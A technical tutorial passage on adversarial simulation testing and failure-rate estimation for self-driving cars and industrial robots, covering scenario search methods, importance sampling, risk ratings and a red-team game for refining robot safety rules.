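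The team tried two changes to the reward. One uses responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules designed so that no collisions occur if everyone follows them. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle with no reaction delay, the RSS minimum safe distance is the braking distance, which is 9.0 m at 11.1 m/s with the team's braking value of 0.7 times gravity. If the car gets closer than that with the obstacle in its path, every time step without sufficient braking counts as improper. A collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps, *f*, exceeds a threshold.

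For runs that end without such a collision, the published reward is −*α* − *βf*, with *α* and *β* positive. This would penalise the adversary for making the car misbehave, so implementations should use −*α* + *βf* instead.

To compare the rewards, the team trained one adversary with each and sampled 1,000 action sequences from both. With the old reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. With the new one, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one case, sensor noise led the car to keep going when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

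Whether the car is at fault depends on the assumed braking deceleration. At 0.4 times gravity, which might suit a wet road, the safe distance rises to 15.7 m, so a car that starts braking at 12 m would be at fault, although it would not be at 0.7 times gravity.

The other change rewards failures that differ from those already found. The program divides each path into *n* segments, takes the centre *c* of each, and calculates the average distance between two paths:

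*D = (1/n) Σᵢ |c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ|*.

A new failure earns more if its *D* from earlier failures is large. With the same number of search iterations, the results were:

| Type of failure | Old reward | Reward for different paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

The search now found two new types of failure, but the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

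### Keeping the adversary plausible

Later projects tried to make the adversary behave more like real traffic. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) introduced STRIVE, which learns a model of normal driving from recorded traffic. The model represents each vehicle's future path by a short list of numbers. The search changes these numbers until a vehicle hits the tested car, while penalizing values that would be unusual in real traffic. Because the recordings contain no collisions, STRIVE relaxes the penalty for the vehicle that is about to collide, which leaves the most important vehicle the least constrained. Even so, that vehicle's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s², compared with 2.00 m/s² in a version without the traffic model.

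STRIVE then checks whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. It keeps the other vehicles on their paths, searches for a safe path for the car, and discards the scenario if it finds none. With a rule-based driving program, the car crashed in 27.4% of the selected scenes after STRIVE's changes, up from 1.2% before, and STRIVE found a safe path for 86.8% of the crashes. The check can count a crash as avoidable when a real car could not have avoided it, because the search uses every vehicle's future path, which a real car does not have. It can also discard an avoidable crash, because the search may miss a safe path that exists.

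The adversary in *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) reacts to the tested car. It starts on a planned path and, shortly before the expected collision, switches to short manoeuvres learned from runs that ended in a crash or near miss. To measure realism, the team compared the adversary's turning, acceleration and time off the road with those of the recorded driver. The average difference was 0.108, 35% lower than the 0.167 of the best earlier generator they tested. This comparison is better evidence of realism than the team's description of the manoeuvres as human-like, because the manoeuvres come from simulated vehicles that follow a simple driver model.

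These methods are harder to apply to a robot cell because, as Huck noted, modelling workers' behaviour takes a lot of data. A model of normal behaviour would also rate a cleaner climbing onto the bench at night as implausible, and rare acts like this can have the worst consequences. An engineer should therefore discard only failures that are physically impossible, such as one that requires a worker to turn round in a twentieth of a second. A failure that requires a worker to sprint in backwards can stay on the list with a low priority until someone estimates how often that would happen.

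### Who could have prevented the crash

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) present CARS, which judges each crash by what a careful driver would have done. It replays the crash with the adversary's path unchanged and a driver model in place of the tested car. If the driver model avoids the collision, CARS holds the tested car responsible. The main driver model follows the "careful and competent" driver standard in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The team also used a Japanese driver model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

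| Driver model | Crashes from CARS that it avoids | Crashes from STRIVE that it avoids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations standard | 88.7% | 7.3% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% | 5.8% |
| RSS | 97.1% | 6.1% |

All three models avoided the collision in 73.8% of the crashes from CARS, and none did in 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the verdict depends on which model the tester picks, so it makes sense to report all three. The published reward trains the adversary to approach and hit the car but doesn't account for responsibility, which the program checks afterwards. The percentages are probably high because the reward encourages a long approach, which gives a careful driver time to brake.

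These figures for STRIVE seem to conflict with those of Rempe and colleagues, who found a safe path for over 80% of STRIVE's crashes. Much of the gap probably arises because the two projects define "avoidable" differently. STRIVE's safe path may involve steering and uses knowledge of the future, while the main driver model in CARS can only brake along the car's original path, after a reaction delay. The two projects also tested different driving software. At roundabouts, where braking often does not resolve a conflict, the main model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes from CARS. A crash can therefore be labelled "not attributable" because the reference driver had too few options. CARS also has no reference driver for crashes with pedestrians or cyclists.

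### Why "unavoidable" does not close a case

We learn little about a tested car from a crash caused entirely by another road user. A machine builder has a wider duty, since the Machinery Regulation also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A worker who runs through a robot cell may be breaking a rule, but the builder still has to plan for it because people run when they are in a hurry.

The jogger who enters from the front of the cell at 2.5 m/s reaches the arm 0.1 s before it stops. With that scanner and brake, no controller could prevent this collision, so a test like the one in CARS would probably find the robot not at fault. But in the simplified cell, 1.25 m of monitored floor would be just enough for the arm to stop in time, and a fence would protect faster runners too. The engineer should therefore ask first whether a better controller could have avoided the failure, and then whether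 a different layout, a guard or a slower arm could have.

The same reasoning can apply to cars. Rempe and colleagues found that most of the head-on and rear collisions in one set of scenarios happened whatever settings their rule-based driving program used. The program could not change lanes, so the crashes were unavoidable for that design but not for every car. If they had discarded these scenarios because the program could not avoid crashing, they would have missed its clearest flaw.

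### Grouping similar failures

A list of 77 failures may contain only a handful of distinct problems. Chambers and colleagues grouped theirs with k-means clustering, which puts runs with similar conditions together. They examined the run nearest the centre of each group and the one farthest from it, since a run very different from the rest may have another cause. Rempe and colleagues grouped crashes by the direction and heading of the other vehicle relative to the tested car.

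Deciding whether two failures are the same is hard. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels on 141 events, the labels matched in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disagreement over what counted as a duplicate. A practical rule is to treat two failures as one if the same correction would remove both. In the cell, collisions with people who walk in from the side at 1.2 m/s and 1.6 m/s count as one failure, because a longer monitored floor at the side would prevent both. A failure involving someone in dark overalls at the front is separate because it needs a different correction, even if the simulated movements look much the same.

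The engineer has to know a failure's cause to apply this rule, so Chambers and colleagues repeated each failure under varied conditions. In one case, the drone ignored a pilot's request for manual control during take-off. It did so in all 20 runs when the request came within a second, in 65% when it came after one to five seconds, and in none after that. The timing mattered because the drone starts take-off in one flight mode and then switches to another, and it ignored requests only in the first mode.

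### Assigning a hazard and a severity

If the search targeted a particular hazard, most of the failures it found already have a label. Failures from untargeted searches need more thought. Some failures show that a requirement is missing rather than a hazard. For example, one drone ignored a return-home command during take-off, and the team concluded that nobody had specified what it should do in that situation.

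The engineer should rate severity for the worst plausible outcome in a group of failures. A search that stops at the first contact may record a light touch when a slightly different posture would have led to a crushed hand. Implausible behaviour can instead inflate the severity. In Stoler and colleagues' comparison, the average collision speed was 2.95 m/s with SEAL and 4.14 m/s with the best earlier generator. For the same vehicles, the slower collision has about half the energy.

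### Reproducing a failure without putting people at risk

Different simulators can give the same wrong result, so engineers should reproduce the most serious failures on real equipment where that is safe. Of the 11 drone cases, eight were real faults in the simulated software, and the developers had independently found only one of these in 18 months. Chambers and colleagues tried six of the eight on a real drone. They left out one because it could have caused a crash on landing and another because they could not control the satellite signal. Four of the six recurred, and in one of these the drone nearly crashed and a standby pilot had to take over. The two that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary for the flight, which the simulator apparently modelled badly.

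The stunt-driving study used simulation to choose the least dangerous conditions for its real trials. The real car peaked at 5.6 m/s, against 12.8 m/s in simulation. The shape of a manoeuvre could be compared directly, but the rate of turning had to be adjusted for speed. Speed also matters when testing the arm in the cell. If the brake slows the arm at a constant rate, halving the arm's speed halves its stopping time and quarters its stopping distance, so a slow trial would make the stop look better than it would at full speed.

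Engineers can run these trials without anyone standing in the cell. They can measure the stopping time at full speed with the cell empty, push a dummy across the monitored floor on a trolley, and put a force gauge on the bench in place of a hand.

A harmless result in simulation is a weak reason to dismiss a failure seen elsewhere. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation predicted about 67% of a physical robot's failures. Another 28 disturbances looked harmless in simulation but made the real robot leave its permitted area. Practitioners who took part in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) found that the simulated failures matched those of real robots, but one said they would still retest in the real world.

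### Four failures from the robot cell

The table applies the six questions to four invented failures. In the last one, a learned controller has replaced the arm's fixed program.

| | Walker from the side | Jogger from the front | Hand inside the bench | Arm lands on a hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | A person at 1.6 m/s arrives 0.19 s before the arm stops | A person at 2.5 m/s arrives 0.1 s before the arm stops | A hand sinks into the solid bench and the force jumps to 9,000 N | The arm presses on a resting hand when an unfamiliar tool is on the bench |
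| Artefact? | No, arithmetic gives the same result | No, arithmetic gives the same result | Yes | Probably not, as it recurs in a second simulator |
| Could it happen? | Yes, people enter there twice a month | Yes, when someone is in a hurry | Not in this form | Yes |
| Avoidable? | With a longer monitored floor | With a longer monitored floor or a fence | Unknown | With a better controller or a force limit |
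| New? | No | Yes, it needs a correction at the front | Not applicable | Yes |
| Hazard | H1, moving arm with a person in reach | H1 | H2, person pressed against an object | H2 |
| Severity | Critical | Critical | Not rated | Critical |
| Next step | Correct the layout | Correct the layout and test with a dummy | Repair the contact model and search again | Reproduce with a force gauge |

The engineers should keep the discarded run and replay it after repairing the contact model. The 9,000 N force is an error, but the arm came down where a hand was resting, and with a solid bench the same movement might still crush the hand.

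## Estimating how often a failure would happen

Before engineers can rate the risk of a failure that remains after sorting, they need to know how often it would happen. The share of adversarial runs that fail doesn't measure this, because the adversary deliberately picks dangerous runs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck hit nothing in 2,000 ordinary simulations. Once adaptive stress testing had learned which errors to add, the truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. Another search method, which aims for likelier and more varied failures, produced crashes in 3.1%. The planner was the same throughout, so the rates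 differ because of how each method picks the errors.

### The operating distribution

The operating distribution, which software engineers also call the operational profile, is how often each situation occurs in the robot's real use. A failure rate means little without it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. The claim is that the system misses at most one person in a million in the environment where it will work. The same detector might do much worse on a foggier line.

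Let *p(x)* be the probability of situation *x* in real use, and let *f(x)* be 1 if the robot fails in it and 0 if not. The probability of failure is then

*μ = Σ p(x) f(x)*.

The simplest way to estimate *μ* is to draw situations from *p* and count the failures. But if a failure happens five times in 100,000 cycles, 1,000 such runs would probably include no failures.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the situations from a different distribution, *q*, which contains more of the dangerous ones, and then corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* leaves the sum unchanged:

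*μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)*.

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from *q*, so *N* test runs give the estimate

*(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)*, with the weight *w(x) = p(x)/q(x)*.

If the test produces a situation a thousand times as often as it would occur under *p*, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure that can happen under *p* can also happen under *q*.

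Suppose that people walk into the invented robot cell from the side in 0.05% of real work cycles. The engineers simulate 1,000 cycles and have someone enter from the side in half of them. Fifty of those 500 cycles end in a collision, and none of the others do.

| | Side approaches | All other cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real cycles | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| Share of test runs | 50% | 50% |
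| Weight of each run | 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001 | 0.9995/0.5 = 1.999 |
| Collisions | 50 | 0 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 50 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.00005 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.00005 per cycle, or 5 collisions in 100,000 cycles. The raw failure rate of 5% is a thousand times too high.

Each run contributes either 0.001 or nothing, so the standard error is

*0.001 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0000069*.

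The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is 3.6 to 6.4 collisions in 100,000 cycles. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to be as precise.

That interval covers only collisions after a side approach. The other 500 runs had no collisions, but a single collision among them would have added 200 in 100,000 to the estimate, forty times its current value. The engineers know a lot about side approaches and much less about everything else. Reporting "5 in 100,000" as the cell's total collision rate would hide that difference.

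The calculation also assumes that within each half of the test, walking speeds and arm positions are as varied as in real life. If the adversary prefers joggers too, the weight needs another factor. Say joggers make up 5% of real side approaches and 50% of the simulated ones. A collision with a jogger then has a weight of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. When the adversary makes a choice at every time step, the factors multiply over the whole run:

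*w = Π p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)*,

where *xₜ* is its choice in state *sₜ*. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show why nothing else appears in the formula. The robot and the simulator respond to a given choice in the same way whoever made it, so their probabilities cancel.

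The tester has to know *q*, which rules out most of the runs from an ordinary search. A tree search changes how it selects sequences after every run, so nobody can say afterwards how likely it was to try a particular one. A sensible procedure is to use the search to find the dangerous regions, fix a sampling distribution that favours them, and then make fresh runs for the estimate. Drawing a share of those runs from the operating distribution also helps. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single surprising failure cannot dominate the estimate.

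### Tests without failures

Random sampling needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who sees no failures in 300,000 independent cycles can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. In general, *n* independent cycles without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n*. The truck's 2,000 simulations without a crash therefore show only that it crashes in fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins, given the assumed sensor errors.

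One failure during the test raises the required number of cycles from 300,000 to about 474,000. If the cell runs 48,000 cycles a year, even a test with no failures takes more than six years on the factory floor, compared with 300 hours at the speed of Huck's simulated workstation.

The formula applies only to cycles drawn from the operating distribution, so failure-free adversarial runs don't count towards the 300,000. The cycles must also be independent, an assumption that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines. If the same worker repeats the same movements for 100 cycles at a time, 300,000 cycles may count as only 3,000 independent ones, which would raise the limit to 1 in 1,000. The robot must also stay the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) restricts its results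 to the time between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings.

Earlier evidence can shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the assessor's stated beliefs and fills in everything else as pessimistically as those beliefs allow. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure before the test that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million. In the worst case the remaining 10% sits just above 1 in 100,000. After *n* failure-free cycles, the assessor's confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 is no lower than

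Suppose a robot's failure rate is either 0.000001 per cycle, with probability 0.9, or 0.00001 per cycle, with probability 0.1. After *n* cycles without a failure, the probability that the lower rate is correct is *0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b)*, where *a = (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ* and *b = (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ* are the chances of getting through *n* cycles without a failure at the lower and higher rates.

This reaches 95% after about 83,000 cycles. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 327,000, which is more than the simple bound requires. The whole reduction in testing comes from the initial 90%, which is hard to justify for a neural network nobody has used before.

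### Methods for rarer failures

In the cell, the engineers already knew that side approaches were dangerous, but engineers testing a learned controller may not know where to concentrate the runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would need more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the humanoid needed for training.

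Their solution was to learn from its past. Weaker versions of the same controller had fallen often during training, and the team, at DeepMind, used those falls to train a second network that predicts how likely a fall is from each starting posture. The test then favours postures with a high predicted risk and weights the results. The table shows how many runs each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate, 95% of the time:

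| Task | Ordinary sampling | With the failure predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

These are more than 14-fold and 34-fold savings. The median savings for finding a single failure were much larger, at 198-fold and 3,100-fold, because an estimate has to cover every weak spot rather than just one. The method also relies on the finished controller failing in roughly the same ways as its predecessors, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

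*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, introduced neural bridge sampling, which breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. The idea is easiest to see in subset simulation, which uses fixed thresholds. Suppose a person comes within 1 m of the moving arm in one cycle out of ten, within 0.6 m in one out of ten of those, and so on through five stages to a collision. The collision probability is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, although no stage involves anything rarer than 1 in 10. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners who test driving systems already use similar techniques and see scenarios with very many parameters as a key limitation.

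Sinha and colleagues replace the hard thresholds with gradual ones and use the slope of the safety score to steer each stage towards failure. Neural networks then reshape neighbouring stages so that they overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to measure. The last column below shows how many times larger the mean-square error of ordinary sampling was with the same number of simulator calls:

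| Test | Failures per 100,000 | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landing a rocket, first design | 2.3 | 108 |
| Landing a rocket, second design | 24 | 11 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Car racing, first network | about 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Car racing, second network | about 1 | 7.8 |

In theory the advantage grows as failures get rarer. The results for the two rockets fit this, but the result for the car in the valley doesn't, probably because the car's failures lie in a thin, irregular region that is hard to sample. The racing networks show why measuring rare failures is useful. Their average scores were nearly identical, 903 and 899, but the network that scored 903 had a disastrous race about two and a half times as often as the other.

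A sampler that misses one kind of failure can look more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Delecki and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right, each time with 50,000 runs. The established cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true value but agreed closely across ten trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. Their own method, which chooses each disturbance according to the current state, found both kinds of fall. Its average error was 6% on the pendulum and between 9% and 18% on a pedestrian crossing and two aircraft systems. Ordinary sampling was off by 28–81%.

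When a few runs account for most of the total weight, the usual confidence interval can also be too narrow. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs.

Estimates for real robot arms are far less precise. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. Even if all 100 succeeded, the failure rate could still be 3%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to get valid limits on real performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such combination reduces the number of real trials needed by at most a quarter, and does not reduce it at all when simulated and real results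 are poorly correlated.

### A crash rate for an automated car

The most complete recent estimate, for a car, comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They simulated traffic in which drivers behave like recorded ones but occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle. They adjusted how often drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes matched real statistics. At each critical moment in a test, the program looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, and weights the result to correct for the increase.

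Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied this to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a model of the University of Michigan's test track. After about 3,500 simulated laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, compared with 3 per million miles for an average human driver.

As a check, Liu and colleagues ran the traffic with human drivers only and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real 3.00. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already tuned the drivers' mistakes to crash data. They also gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes due to poor perception. These problems don't change the main conclusion, because a tenfold error would only reduce the thousandfold gap to a hundredfold one. An error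 that size would matter a great deal for a car about as safe as a human driver.

The published formula for the adversarial vehicle gives probabilities that add up to 3,000 instead of 1, and it has no term for ordinary manoeuvres. Implementers should instead use the weighted average of ordinary and dangerous manoeuvres that Liu and colleagues describe in the text. Without the ordinary ones, the test would never produce a crash that begins with a manoeuvre the program considers harmless.

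### Revising the risk rating

When a risk matrix defines likelihood in events per year, the engineers multiply the collision rate per cycle by the number of cycles per year. At 48,000 cycles a year, 5 collisions in 100,000 cycles is 2.4 collisions a year. The original rating for the side approach was based on the assumption that the arm hits one visitor in 50, which gave 0.48 collisions a year. In the simulation, it hit one in ten. The likelihood rises from "probable" to "frequent", but the risk level for a critical injury is High in both cases.

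The simulation also provides something the original rating lacked, a spread of severities. Suppose the contact forces in the 50 collisions translate into injuries as follows:

| Severity | Collisions in the test | Collisions per year | Likelihood | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 30 | 1.44 | Frequent | Medium |
| Marginal | 15 | 0.72 | Probable | Serious |
| Critical | 5 | 0.24 | Probable | High |

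The hazard keeps its High rating, but that rating now depends on only five runs. The 95% interval for the critical collisions is roughly 0.08 to 0.56 a year, and the lower end counts as "occasional", which would make the level Serious, so the rating is better recorded as "Serious to High". If typical injuries in the three classes lead to 5, 30 and 200 lost working days, the expected loss is about 77 days a year, compared with 0.48 × 200 = 96 under the original guess. Collisions are five times as frequent as the engineers thought, but the total harm is slightly lower because most of them are mild.

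Splitting a hazard into enough severity classes would make every row look rare, so the engineers should always compare the total as well.

Converting impact to injury is another source of error. For cars, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, use the closing speed at the moment of collision, which earlier research found to be a good predictor of whether a pedestrian dies. They then calculate the expected severity, the worst case, and measures borrowed from finance that concentrate on the worst few per cent of outcomes. Severities need the same weights as failures, because the choice of search can affect how severe the collisions it finds are. In the truck tests of Warner and colleagues, the average squared impact speed was 43% higher with adaptive stress testing than with the other search, for the same planner. The weights make no difference to the split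 in the robot cell, but only because all 50 collisions have the same weight.

### When the operating distribution is wrong

The least reliable number in the worked example is the 0.05% of cycles in which people are assumed to enter from the side. If the true rate is 0.1%, every weight doubles and so does the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

Suppose the engineers estimated the share of cycles with a side entry by recording 10,000 cycles, which took about ten weeks, and counting five entries. With so few entries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016% to 0.117%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of 1.6 to 11.7 collisions in 100,000 cycles, compared with only 3.6 to 6.4 from the uncertainty in the simulation. Another thousand simulation runs would therefore help little, while a full year of recordings, with perhaps 24 entries, would narrow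 the wider range to between 3.2 and 7.4. To know the share to within 10%, the engineers would have to record for about 17 years.

Data on human behaviour are scarce for other reasons too. People behave differently when they know a camera is running, and a new vending machine on the far side of the cell could change everyone's route. Some circumstances also tend to occur together, which a simple model ignores. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which maps where robot arms fail at picking and placing objects, acknowledges that it varies parameters independently even though mass and size, for example, usually increase together. In the cell, people who cut in from the side may do so because they are in a hurry. If 10% of all visitors jog but half of the side visitors do, a model with independent parameters underestimates jogging from the side by a factor of five.

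Small errors in assumptions can matter even for a controller with a mathematical proof of safety. The proof for the car in the valley covered every starting position in a certain range, provided the car began at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, it missed its target score 1.6 times in 100,000. Their own method assumes the operating distribution is known, and they warn that a gap between the assumed and real distributions could make people overconfident.

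Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensor errors by assuming errors as large as the specification allows. Any sensor that meets the specification should then do at least as well. This works well for missing data when the specification covers everything that matters. Their specification treats the error at each time step as independent, so we learn little from it about a sensor that is wrong in the same direction for several seconds. The method also can't be applied to hurried workers, because nobody can write a specification for them.

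### When to give a range, or no number

What the engineers can report depends on what they know:

| What they know | What they can report |
| --- | --- |
| Measured real frequencies, known sampling probabilities, and several failures | An estimate with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the frequencies |
| Real frequencies only to within a factor of ten or so | A range, from the lowest and highest plausible frequency |
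| No failures in independent runs from the operating distribution | An upper limit |
| Failures from a search whose sampling probabilities nobody recorded | The failures and their severity, without a frequency |
| How the robot responds to a behaviour, but not how often people behave that way | The chance of harm if the behaviour occurs |

The last row is useful for hazards like the cleaner climbing onto the bench at night, which was rated "improbable" only by guesswork. The engineers can simulate the climb. Suppose the arm strikes the cleaner's head in 20% of the runs. For a catastrophic injury, the matrix rates the risk High once the likelihood reaches 0.01 a year, which would take 0.05 climbs a year, or one every 20 years. The engineers don't know how often the cleaner climbs onto the bench, but they can ask the night supervisor whether it happens at least that often.

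## Correcting the robot and testing it again

Engineers choose a correction in the order set by ISO 12100, starting with safer design, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and training. Safer design comes first because an arm that cannot reach people cannot hit them, even if they miss or ignore a yellow warning line or a scanner fails to detect them.

For the side approach to the invented robot cell, the options look like this:

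| Kind of correction | Change | Effect on someone walking in at 1.6 m/s | What could go wrong now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Move the arm 0.3 m away from the side and let the scanner cover the freed floor | The arm is at rest when they arrive | Less room between the arm and whatever stands opposite |
| Design | Run the arm at 60% speed, so that it stops in about 0.3 s | The arm stops just in time | Longer cycles, so impatient workers reach in early |
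| Safeguard | Put a fence along the side | They cannot get in | The arm can pin someone against the fence |
| Warning | Paint a yellow line and train the staff | Fewer people come, but the arm still hits some of them | People get used to the line |

The order shows engineers where to start, but the first correction may not be enough. A jogger at 2.5 m/s crosses 0.8 m in 0.32 s, so moving the arm or slowing it to 60% does not protect them, but the fence does. In the simulation, there were 2.4 collisions from the side a year. Even if the yellow line halved the number of side entries, 1.2 collisions a year would remain, which is still "frequent" in the risk matrix.

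### Searching the corrected cell

Suppose the engineers choose the fence and give it a gate for maintenance. They replay the 50 simulated collisions in which the worker approached from the side, and none now ends in a collision because the fence stops the worker. This confirms little more than that the fence is in the model. The scenario space was defined before the fence was added, so a new search needs to include new actions, such as climbing over the fence, walking round to the front, opening the gate and propping it open.

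The hazard analysis also needs to be repeated, because a correction can introduce new unsafe control actions. For example, if opening the gate now stops the arm, the controller could release the stop when the gate closes while someone is still inside.

The fence can also make an injury worse. A worker beside the arm could previously step back, but now the arm may press them against the fence (H2). The new search therefore has to check contact force as well as movement.

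Correcting a learned controller is harder, because no line of code contains the mistake. Engineers can add a rule that overrides the network or retrain it on examples of the dangerous situation.

### From a list of hazards to training data

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a way to produce such examples. The paper illustrates the method with a humanoid robot that puts a can on a table in a kindergarten, where a local rule requires objects to stand at least 10 cm from the edge.

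1. **Assets.** List everything that needs protection, without ranking or filtering: children, teachers, the robot, the furniture, the kindergarten's reputation.
2. **Exposure modes.** For each asset, list the ways it could come to harm, whatever the cause. A child, for instance, is exposed to falling objects.
3. **Hazard scenarios.** Turn each exposure mode into a chain of events. The robot puts the can 2 cm from the edge, a running child bumps the table, and the can falls.
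4. **Synthetic data.** Build the room in a simulator, vary the tables, cans and lighting, and label every scene.
5. **Training.** Train models on these scenes to find table edges and to override the robot's planner when a placement breaks the rule.

The labels in step 4 are a weak point. In the example, they depend only on distance, so a can more than 10 cm from the edge counts as safe. A model trained on these labels learns the 10 cm rule whether or not 10 cm is enough.

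The two researchers and a third colleague give formal definitions that help to separate the rule from the danger. Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*, define a scenario as a finite sequence of states,

*c = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)*,

in which each state can follow from the one before. Two functions judge each state *s*:

- *h(s)* = 1 if the state is hazardous, and 0 if not.
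- *r(s)* = 1 if the state satisfies the safety rule, and 0 if it breaks the rule.

A scenario is hazardous if *h* = 1 in at least one of its states, and it breaks the rule if *r* = 0 in at least one state. Two mappings connect these functions to the hazard analysis. *E(a)* is the set of exposure modes of asset *a*, and *G(e)* is the set of hazardous scenarios that follow from exposure mode *e*.

Because *h* and *r* are separate, they can disagree, and the disagreements show where the rule needs work:

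| | Rule kept | Rule broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No hazard** | The can stands in the middle of the table. | The can stands 8 cm from the edge and nobody touches the table. The rule may be too strict. |
| **Hazard** | The can falls although the robot put it 11 cm from the edge. The rule is too weak. | The can falls after the robot put it 2 cm from the edge. |

### One round of the game

Listing every scenario by hand is impossible even for one room, so Dorofeev and colleagues propose a game. An adversary, the "red team", constructs scenes and scores a point when the simulation ends in a hazard. It may use only the objects in the room and must obey the laws of physics. A defender, the "blue team", then revises the safety rules to prevent that scene, and the adversary looks for a hazard that the revised rules still allow. People or programs can play either side.

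Here is a round in the kindergarten, with invented numbers. After a bump, a can that starts to slide at speed *v* travels

*v² / (2μg)*,

the same formula as for a braking car, with *μ* now the friction between can and table. On a dry table with *μ* = 0.3, a can that starts at 0.6 m/s slides 6 cm and stays on. The adversary therefore adds spilled water, which halves the friction and doubles the slide to 12 cm.

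| State | What happens | *r* | *h* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *s₁* | The robot releases the can with its centre 11 cm from the edge of the wet table. | 1 | 0 |
| *s₂* | A child bumps the table, and the can starts to slide at 0.6 m/s. | 1 | 0 |
| *s₃* | The can drops over the edge beside the child. | 1 | 1 |

In the table, the rule applies only at the moment the gripper opens. Otherwise every falling can would break the 10 cm rule as it moved toward the edge, and the log would record the child's bump as the robot's error.

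The adversary scores a point for the fall, and the defender raises the minimum distance from the edge to 15 cm. That prevents this fall, but a bump that starts the can at 0.67 m/s defeats the new rule. The defender can keep raising the minimum, but the distance needed grows with the square of the can's starting speed. At 1.2 m/s the can slides 49 cm, so a table less than 98 cm wide has no permitted spot. The distance needed therefore depends on how hard the adversary is allowed to bump the table, and somebody has to set that limit in the hazard analysis. The order of risk reduction suggests that putting the can on a tray with a rim would be a better fix.

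The proposal has practical strengths. The log contains both failed and successful attacks, so it supplies safe and unsafe examples close to the boundary between them. An engineer can trace each new rule to the scene that prompted it, and a household can play the game again after buying furniture. But the scoring does not penalize a defender for making the robot useless. For example, a defender who forbids the robot to put anything on any table will never lose because a can fell. The score should therefore also include the share of ordinary tasks that the robot can still do.

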